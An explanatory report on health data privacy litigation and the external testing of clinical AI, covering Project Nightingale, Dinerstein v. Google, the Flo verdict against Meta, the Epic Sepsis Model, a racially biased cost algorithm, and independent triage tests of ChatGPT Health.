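OCR, which enforces HIPAA, opened an investigation within days. Its director, Roger Severino, said it wanted to learn more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records". Four Democratic House leaders also wrote to the two chief executives, calling the project "disturbing", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Congressional leaders demand information on Google Ascension project by Dec. 6*.

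OCR has never published an outcome. In July 2021 a journalist filed a Freedom of Information Act request for OCR's questions to the companies and their replies. The request, which Feathers (2021) made public as *Project Nightingale investigation documents*, was still marked "In Process" in April 2024, with no records attached. OCR closes many inquiries without an announcement, so its silence does not suggest that it found a violation. But without a published outcome, Ascension's patients never learned whether OCR agreed with the companies, and Google cannot cite a finding in its favour.

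### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago removed patients' names from the records it shared with Google, a precaution that would not have worked for Ascension's search tool. The university and Google began a research partnership in 2017 to build models that predict medical events, partly to reduce hospital readmissions. According to District Judge Pallmeyer's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the university gave Google the "de-identified" records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016.

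The records still had dates of service and clinicians' free-text notes, as Google's researchers disclosed in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar and colleagues, 2018). They added that the notes had also been de-identified. Their models predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions and long stays more accurately than the older scoring methods they tested.

Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019 on behalf of himself and other patients. He argued that removing names does little to hide people from a company that knows as much about them as Google does. For example, suppose a patient's phone reports its location to Google, arriving at the hospital on a Monday evening and leaving on Thursday morning. Perhaps a dozen records show a stay with those dates. If the phone returns for a night in October,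 probably only one record matches both visits, and Google can link that record to the patient's name. Clinicians' notes could narrow the search further, since they may include a patient's job or an unusual accident, which software that removes names and addresses can miss.

The simplest way for a hospital to make records count as de-identified under HIPAA is to remove 18 types of identifier, including admission and discharge dates. But keeping the dates was not necessarily unlawful, because HIPAA also lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which can include dates, for research if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. Google's agreement with the university limited it to specific research activities and barred it from trying to identify patients, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC, No. 20-3134 (7th Cir. 2023)* (2023).

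HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein claimed instead that the university had broken a contract based partly on its privacy notice. He also asked the courts to recognise a new ground for suing over breaches of medical confidentiality. According to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*, Pallmeyer dismissed most of the case in 2020 because Dinerstein had not stated a valid legal claim, and she doubted that Illinois law would recognise the new ground.

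In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Dinerstein lacked "standing". Federal courts can hear a case only if the defendant has caused the plaintiff a concrete injury or is about to. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, only that it could, and Google had promised in writing not to. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the ruling "a major win for privacy compliance officers".

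A court can reasonably require more than a theoretical risk, because otherwise almost any sharing of research data could lead to a lawsuit. There was no evidence that Google had matched records to users, but a patient in Dinerstein's position could not get such evidence, because any matching would happen on Google's computers. The lawsuit therefore failed because of Google's written promise, although it might have tested whether Google was keeping that promise. As with Andrew Prismall's claim over the Royal Free records, the courts never decided whether the company should have had the data.

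### What the apps promised

Google and Ascension had not told patients about Nightingale, so they had made them no specific promise to break. The FTC had a more straightforward complaint against three consumer health companies, alleging that they had not done what they told users they would. Flo Health settled in 2021, and GoodRx and BetterHelp settled in 2023, all without admitting wrongdoing.

Flo, which runs a popular app for tracking periods and pregnancies, had promised to keep users' health information private and use it only to provide the app's services. According to the FTC, it sent Facebook, Google and other companies records of what users did in the app, including entries showing that a user was pregnant. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* explains that these records did not include names, but Flo linked them to an "ad identifier", a code that helps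 advertisers recognise the same phone across different apps. Flo stopped in early 2019, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the practice. Its settlement with the FTC required it to notify users and get their permission before sharing health information again, but did not require it to pay anything.

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had told users that it would never share their health information with advertisers. The FTC found that in August 2019 GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and high blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook. Facebook matched these to user profiles so that GoodRx could show those people health-related ads. GoodRx also displayed a seal on its telehealth page suggesting that it complied with HIPAA. It paid $1.5 million and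 accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

BetterHelp sells online therapy. It asked new customers about topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep their answers private. But the FTC alleged that it gave Facebook customers' email addresses and told it that they had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. The advertising brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp had left most decisions about Facebook advertising to a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing and had little training in protecting health information. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million, which the FTC used for partial refunds, and accepted a similar ban on sharing health data for advertising.

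BetterHelp said its advertising methods were standard in the industry, much as Google had said of Nightingale. This was a fairly good defense for Google, because hospitals do use contractors this way and HIPAA permits it, but a poor one for BetterHelp, because its customers had relied on what the company told them rather than on industry practice.

The two sets of cases also needed different remedies. Ascension already had the contract that HIPAA requires, so another legal check would probably have approved Nightingale again. The companies lost patients' trust because they had not told patients about the project. At Flo, GoodRx and BetterHelp, somebody needed to compare the privacy policy with the data leaving the company. This comparison is legally simple, but the people who write the policy need to know what the marketing staff and the software are doing.

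The penalties were small, partly because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can fine a company for breaking a specific rule. When the FTC settled with Flo, two of its commissioners argued that it should also have accused Flo of violating the Health Breach Notification Rule. Later in 2021, the FTC announced that the rule covered health apps. GoodRx was the first company the FTC penalised under the rule.

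### The verdict against Meta

Flo's users themselves sued Flo and the companies that had received their data. Their case got much further than Dinerstein's or Prismall's, going to trial in July 2025. On 1 August, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had broken California privacy law. It was the first major privacy verdict against a large technology company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women's Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025).

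The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Meta received data from the Flo app. Every new user had to complete a survey that asked whether she wanted to get pregnant or just track her cycle, when her last period had started, and how long her periods and cycles usually lasted. Flo had built the app with a software development kit from Meta, a package of ready-made code that measures how people use an app and can help target advertising. The kit ran only when the app triggered it, and Flo's developers chose which actions to record. They set up "Custom Events" that captured information about menstruation and pregnancy, which the kit sent to Meta.

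Flo argued that every version of its privacy policy had let it use outside analytics and share de-identified information, according to Tom's Guide's *Jury finds Meta illegally collected data from women's health app Flo*. Meta argued that nobody had proved it obtained the data "intentionally"; Flo had decided what to record. But when Judge James Donato allowed the class action, he pointed to evidence that Meta and Google had used the data for their own commercial gain and had tried to keep collecting it after Flo sought to remove their code. The jury took about three hours to reach a unanimous verdict against Meta.

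The claim against Meta relied on a state law against eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without consent, which applied whether or not the conversation was about health. Medical privacy law played no part in the verdict. The plaintiffs had also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality act, but Donato told them during the trial that they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence did not fit the act's definitions of a patient, a health care provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled.

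Flo's uniform sign-up process helped the plaintiffs because users had all seen the same privacy promises and completed much the same survey, so the jury could decide their claims together. Prismall's claim had failed because 1.6 million hospital patients had too little in common. Donato also took a broader view of injury than the Seventh Circuit had in *Dinerstein*. He found that Flo's users had lost control over access to their private information, and that this was a concrete injury even if the data were later anonymised. The Flo plaintiffs also had stronger facts, since Meta had received their data without their consent, while Google had received the Chicago records from a hospital under an agreement not to identify anyone.

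In September 2025 Donato refused to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or narrow the class. *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025) reported that Meta was preparing to appeal. The jury had decided only that Meta was liable, and the amount of damages depends largely on how many Californians were affected. According to Meta (2026), the plaintiffs want $5,000 for each and say there could be about 1.6 million of them, for a total of $8 billion. In August 2026, when the court had still not set an amount, *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) put the possible total at $6 billion.

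The other defendants paid far less. Google settled for $48 million and Flo for $8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026). A settlement from Flurry, an analytics company, brought the total to $59.5 million, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*. That is about $5 for each of the roughly 12 million class members before legal fees, although only people who submit a claim will be paid. On 29 October 2026 Donato said he would give final approval to the settlements. He also cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

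Similar claims now involve health care providers. In November 2026 a federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users who say that Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. Certification allows the users to sue as a group, but no court has yet decided whether they are right. A hospital may comply with HIPAA when it shares records with its contractors and still have put an advertising company's code on its appointments page.

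### Deleting the model as well as the data

If a company trains a model on data it should not have had, the model retains what it learned even after the company deletes the data, and the company can go on using or selling the model. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to destroy the models too, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

The FTC used this remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-management app that children as young as eight used to record their weight, food and exercise. American law requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. According to the FTC, Kurbo's sign-up process made it easy for younger children to avoid this requirement by claiming to be older. Hundreds of them later changed their birth dates in the app to show that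 they were under 13, and WW let them keep using it. In a settlement, WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had collected illegally and destroy any models or algorithms it had developed from that data.

For a company the size of WW, losing a model could matter more than the fine. That risk also gives companies a reason to settle their right to data before training, since deleting the data later would not fix the problem. But an order to delete a model works only if the company has kept track of which data went into which model. The order is also much harsher when the improper data are a small part of a large training set. A company can retrain a diet app's recommendation system fairly cheaply, but a frontier lab that had to discard a general-purpose model over one set of medical records would lose an enormous investment, and a regulator might hesitate to demand that.

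The remedy also applies only to the companies named in the order. In the Flo litigation, the plaintiffs presented evidence that Meta had used the app's data for machine learning as well as advertising. The FTC's 2021 settlement was with Flo alone. It required Flo to tell the companies that had received users' health information to destroy it, but did not require Meta to delete any model it had trained with that information.

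## What happened when clinical software was sold before outside testing?

The American privacy cases were about how companies obtained and shared people's data, but a company with full rights to its data can still sell a product that works badly. American hospitals had bought and were already using software to predict sepsis, choose patients for extra care and write clinical notes when outsiders began to question its performance or the sellers' claims.

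The usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing a model on patients and sites that were not used to build it. Preferably, people independent of the developer run the test. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, explains that a model that does well in research may do worse in a new hospital because patients, medical practice and record quality differ between hospitals.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

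Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors. It calculated a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerted staff if the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

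Epic had developed and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, largely because it came with software they already had. By 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. One of them was the University of Michigan's health system, where Karandeep Singh chaired a committee on the use of machine learning. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but Singh found that nobody independent had checked that claim.

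Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues published their own test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use by then.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) took this to mean the model was correct 63% of the time, a common misreading. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital also needs to know what happens when it turns the ranking into alerts.

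The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two-thirds. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a positive predictive value of 12%. About 7% of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the chance that a patient had it. Staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Checking again after every alert for sepsis that would develop within four hours would have taken 109 checks per case.

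Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. The other roughly 680 received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model did flag 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, which was what hospitals wanted it to do.

Epic's figures were so much better mainly because it had defined sepsis differently. It identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A patient's score could therefore rise because a doctor already suspected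 an infection. Singh did not fault Epic's analysis, but thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on ordinary wards would use a higher threshold and see fewer false alarms. Jercich also quotes Epic as saying the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

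Each hospital has to balance false alarms against missed cases when it sets the threshold. A higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above two-thirds, and changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic had more favorable evidence from Prisma Health in South Carolina, where a study of 11,500 patients linked the software to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Both studies could be right, because even a crude alert may help if it gets a nurse to the bedside sooner. But the Prisma result does not show that the model itself saved lives, because a hospital that introduces sepsis alerts may be improving its sepsis care in other ways too.

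Epic also objected that the study ignored the analysis and tuning that a hospital must do before using the model. This left each hospital responsible for finding out whether the model worked on its own patients. Michigan had a machine learning committee and researchers who could do this, but a small hospital might have neither.

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic had begun work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of organ failure, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, after Epic had collected its data but two years before it released the model.

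### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This is expensive, so many use an algorithm to decide whom to offer it to. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one of the most widely used algorithms gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. New York regulators identified the algorithm as UnitedHealth's Impact Pro in a letter quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

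The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and the health system treated that prediction as a measure of need. But cost also depends on how much care a patient manages to get. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease, but one cannot easily take time off work or get to a clinic. That patient has fewer appointments, costs the insurer less and gets a lower score.

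Obermeyer and his colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

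To estimate how many Black patients this had kept out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it comes from the simulation, not from a real algorithm. The researchers also trained new models on the same data, which produced a smaller gain. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted cost, compared with 26.7% in one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

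Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because the hospital also asked them to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and the researchers calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sells the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading", Healthcare Finance News reported. It said that the researchers had confirmed that the model predicted cost well, and that health systems should use it alongside other information. The researchers agreed that it predicted cost well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but they disagreed with Optum about whether health systems should use predicted cost to decide who needs help.

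Outside testing was not enough in this case. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten such algorithms in 2016, including this one, but had judged them on how well they predicted cost. That was the developer's own measure of success, so the test could not reveal the problem. Obermeyer and his colleagues found it because they had patients' diagnoses and lab results as well as their bills, and could see exactly what the algorithm was built to predict.

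After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. The two then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The industry as a whole was slower to change. Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms he had studied were still in use. He urged public health programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state what they predict and whose accuracy holds up on independent data. (He has an interest in this, having co-founded a company that offers such tests, though it does so free of charge.)

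### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals generative AI that summarised patients' conditions and drafted notes for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Such software can "hallucinate", or produce false statements that look like facts, and a false statement in a patient's notes could lead to the wrong treatment.

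Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the Texas attorney general's office investigated and said these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

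A rate this low is very hard to prove. If it means severe errors per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also have to agree on which errors were severe. A company can greatly lower its rate by defining "severe" narrowly, and a hospital would not know unless the company explained its definition.

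The settlement, announced on 18 September 2024, mainly required disclosure. For five years, Pieces had to disclose what its accuracy figures meant or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, have an outside auditor substantiate them. It also had to tell customers about known risks and limitations, and about misuses that could make errors more likely. Texas's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

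Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also noted that the attorney general could end the agreement after one year. The settlement did not establish whether the stated rate was accurate. Like the FTC's cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, this case concerned what a company had told its customers. The attorney general would have had much less to object to if a company had sold the same software without advertising an error rate.

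### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Epic's second sepsis model has now had a large independent test, with much better results. Wong, who had worked on the 2021 study, and his colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new model performed better than the old one on every measure at every site.

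Wong and colleagues did not publish the test until February 2026, more than three years after Epic released the new version of the model. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and over 100 organisations were still using the original. Outside tests of the original had found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

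False alarms are still a problem. When the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The AUCs also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless one is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

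The results also depend on what researchers count as a prediction. The highest AUCs come from treating each hospital stay as a single case, which gives the model many chances to be right. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. The four-hour figures are probably more relevant to a nurse who has just received an alert.

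It would have been better to run both models silently and compare them before either affected patients' care. The researchers could not do this because the hospitals already relied on the alerts. They also did not measure whether the new model reduces deaths.

Hospitals cannot predict how a model will perform for them from one good external validation elsewhere, especially if each hospital trains the model on its own patients. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model locally. They cite a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues as evidence that health systems commonly introduce such tools without local testing.

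## How have frontier labs brought health records into chatbots?

People who connect their medical records to a chatbot cannot test it the way a hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients, though few hospitals do. They rely on what the company and outside researchers publish. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health in January 2026 included no test results. The first independent test, published the following month, found that the product advised less urgent care than patients needed in 52% of emergencies, a figure based on only two illnesses.

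### The January launch

ChatGPT Health began as a separate section of ChatGPT. Users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask ChatGPT to explain a blood test or help them prepare for an appointment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

On 7 January OpenAI opened a waitlist and said it would start with a small group of users. It excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where data protection law covers chatbot companies directly, and gave no reason. Only Americans could connect medical records, through b.well, a company that links to health providers' systems.

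OpenAI promised to store Health conversations and files separately from the user's other chats, with extra encryption, and to keep separate "memories", the details ChatGPT saves to personalise later answers. ChatGPT could bring a detail such as a recent house move from an ordinary chat into Health, but would not carry health information back into ordinary chats. OpenAI said it would not train its foundation models on Health conversations. Encryption makes stored records harder to steal, but ChatGPT has to read them to answer questions about them, so users also depended on OpenAI to follow its rules.

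Over two years, more than 260 physicians had given OpenAI feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, helping it work out what makes a health answer useful or harmful. OpenAI evaluated the model behind Health with HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. But the announcement included no scores and no figure for how often the product missed an emergency.

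OpenAI said Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a statement that matters under medical device law. But it also said that physicians had shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, which is close to what a triage nurse does. Someone who asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday will probably act on the answer, whatever OpenAI says the product is for.

### The Nature Medicine test

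Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch and finished two days later. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026).

They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. That made 60 vignettes, or short written cases. Three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers:

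- A: monitor the problem at home;
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours;
- D: go to the emergency room now.

For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, starting a new conversation each time, which gave 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance.

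In cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best with problems of medium urgency. It was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time when the patient should see one within two days. It over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could safely monitor at home. The rate was 95% without test results or other findings and 34% with them. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, but under-triage can be fatal, so the 52% under-triage rate got most of the attention.

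The supplement to the paper shows where that number came from. The table gives the number of responses that under-triaged each emergency.

| Emergency | With test results or other findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
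| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% comes from the first two rows and represents 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two illnesses. (Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.) The researchers tested the other four emergencies separately from the 960 responses and left them out of the 52%, because their symptoms are unmistakable. Including them would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%.

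The 16 responses to a vignette are not independent, because they all concern the same patient with the same symptoms. A doctor who is asked about one asthma patient 16 times, with only the patient's race, gender and insurance changed, may give 16 wrong answers because of a single mistaken belief that the patient can wait. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose. If they had used the stroke scenario in place of asthma, the same product would have under-triaged 5 of 64 emergencies, or 8%.

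Repeating the vignettes was still useful because the researchers also wanted to test whether irrelevant details change the advice. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of race or gender. Their tests for these effects accounted for the repeated cases, but a simple percentage like the 52% does not.

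The individual failures are worrying, even if they are weak evidence about emergencies in general. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The version with test results also showed raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which the researchers took as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health called the situation "unstable" in one response, but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It mishandled the ketoacidosis case only when given the lab results. It correctly identified ketoacidosis as a possibility, but then treated normal readings, such as potassium, as reassuring.

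### The suicide alerts

OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct people at high risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line. The researchers checked whether this alert appeared in 224 responses to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when people described how they would harm themselves.

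The alert's behavior is better described as "erratic" than "inverted". The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the person had identified a method and in 25 of 128 when the person had not, and nearly all of these alerts came from two scenarios. The clearest fault was in one of the highest-risk scenarios, where the alert always appeared when lab results and vital signs were left out and never when they were included, even though those readings have no bearing on whether somebody needs a crisis line.

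### Was the test fair?

Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said Ramaswamy's study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model. But one peer reviewer called the study's methods "rigorous and well documented", according to the review file published with the paper.

OpenAI has a point that the test differed from typical use. The researchers told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to pick one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Real patients can answer questions, and they rarely write messages that neatly list lab values and reference ranges.

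In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rules matter. They first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency room when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times in the first format and all 25 times in the second. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats.

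This seems to support OpenAI, but the researchers' second experiment complicated the picture. They gave six models the original 60 vignettes, and found that the models did slightly worse when they answered patient-style messages in their own words (79% correct) than with the original exam-style prompt (82%). For the four emergency vignettes behind the 52%, the under-triage rate was:

- 17% with the original prompt;
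- 50% when patients described the same facts naturally and the model answered freely;
- 21% when patients described them naturally and the model had to pick a letter.

Much of the difference comes from scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage included advice to get care the same day. Many also included advice to go to the emergency room under certain conditions, such as high blood sugar. The four-point scale has no option for "today", so the graders recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, but the patient could not reply in either study.

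To their credit, Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew a claim they made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation "rescues" the models. They also admit that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

They also question whether the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room. The physician who checked their results did not think sending the patient there was the only defensible answer. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, so if the physician is right, part of the 52% reflects a disagreement between doctors.

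But the exam format cannot explain everything. When the six models received the original prompt for the asthma patient with test results, they chose the emergency room in all 12 attempts, whereas ChatGPT Health had chosen "within 24 to 48 hours." According to the study log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, so the better results probably reflect better models. The newer models still had difficulty with the case without test results, sending that patient to the emergency room in only 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt.

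The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and the retest does not provide a better one. The retest also did not examine the suicide alerts, which are part of the product rather than the underlying model. OpenAI's point about continuous updates also applies to good results, because a reassuring test goes out of date when the model changes. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard biomedical informatics professor who did not work on the study, said independent evaluation should be "routine, not optional".

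None of this is much evidence about the tasks that most people might bring to such a product. The American Academy of Family Physicians notes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots can help with lower-stakes tasks, such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for a doctor. A product can be good at these tasks and unreliable in an emergency, but the same person may try it for both.

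### Opening to American adults

In January OpenAI planned to reach all web and iOS users "in the coming weeks", but it did not open the product, now called Health in ChatGPT, until 23 July, and then only to adults in the United States. By then the separate space, the most distinctive protection in January, had become optional. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that early users had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it. OpenAI decided to let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission, so that it could, for example, consider an allergy when suggesting a restaurant. ChatGPT asks for permission each time by default, but users can choose to always allow access.

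OpenAI also changed its promises about how it uses health data. In January it had said it would not train its foundation models on any conversation in Health. In July it promised this only for connected records and conversations that use them, and added that it would not use them to target ads. Other conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting, so OpenAI may train on symptoms that someone types in without drawing on connected records, unless they have turned training off.

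In its January announcement, OpenAI had also said that memories from Health would stay in Health. Under the July terms, ChatGPT can form memories from Health conversations and use them to personalise future chats. OpenAI says it does not create memories "directly" from connected records, but ChatGPT could apparently still remember a diagnosis that comes up in conversation. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation.

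DeepMind's promise to keep NHS records apart from Google also weakened as the product changed hands. OpenAI's users have far more control than the Royal Free's patients did, since they choose to connect their records and can refuse each request. OpenAI's change is also understandable, because a separate space protects little if people have most of their health conversations elsewhere. But early users who valued the separation had to rely on a permission setting instead.

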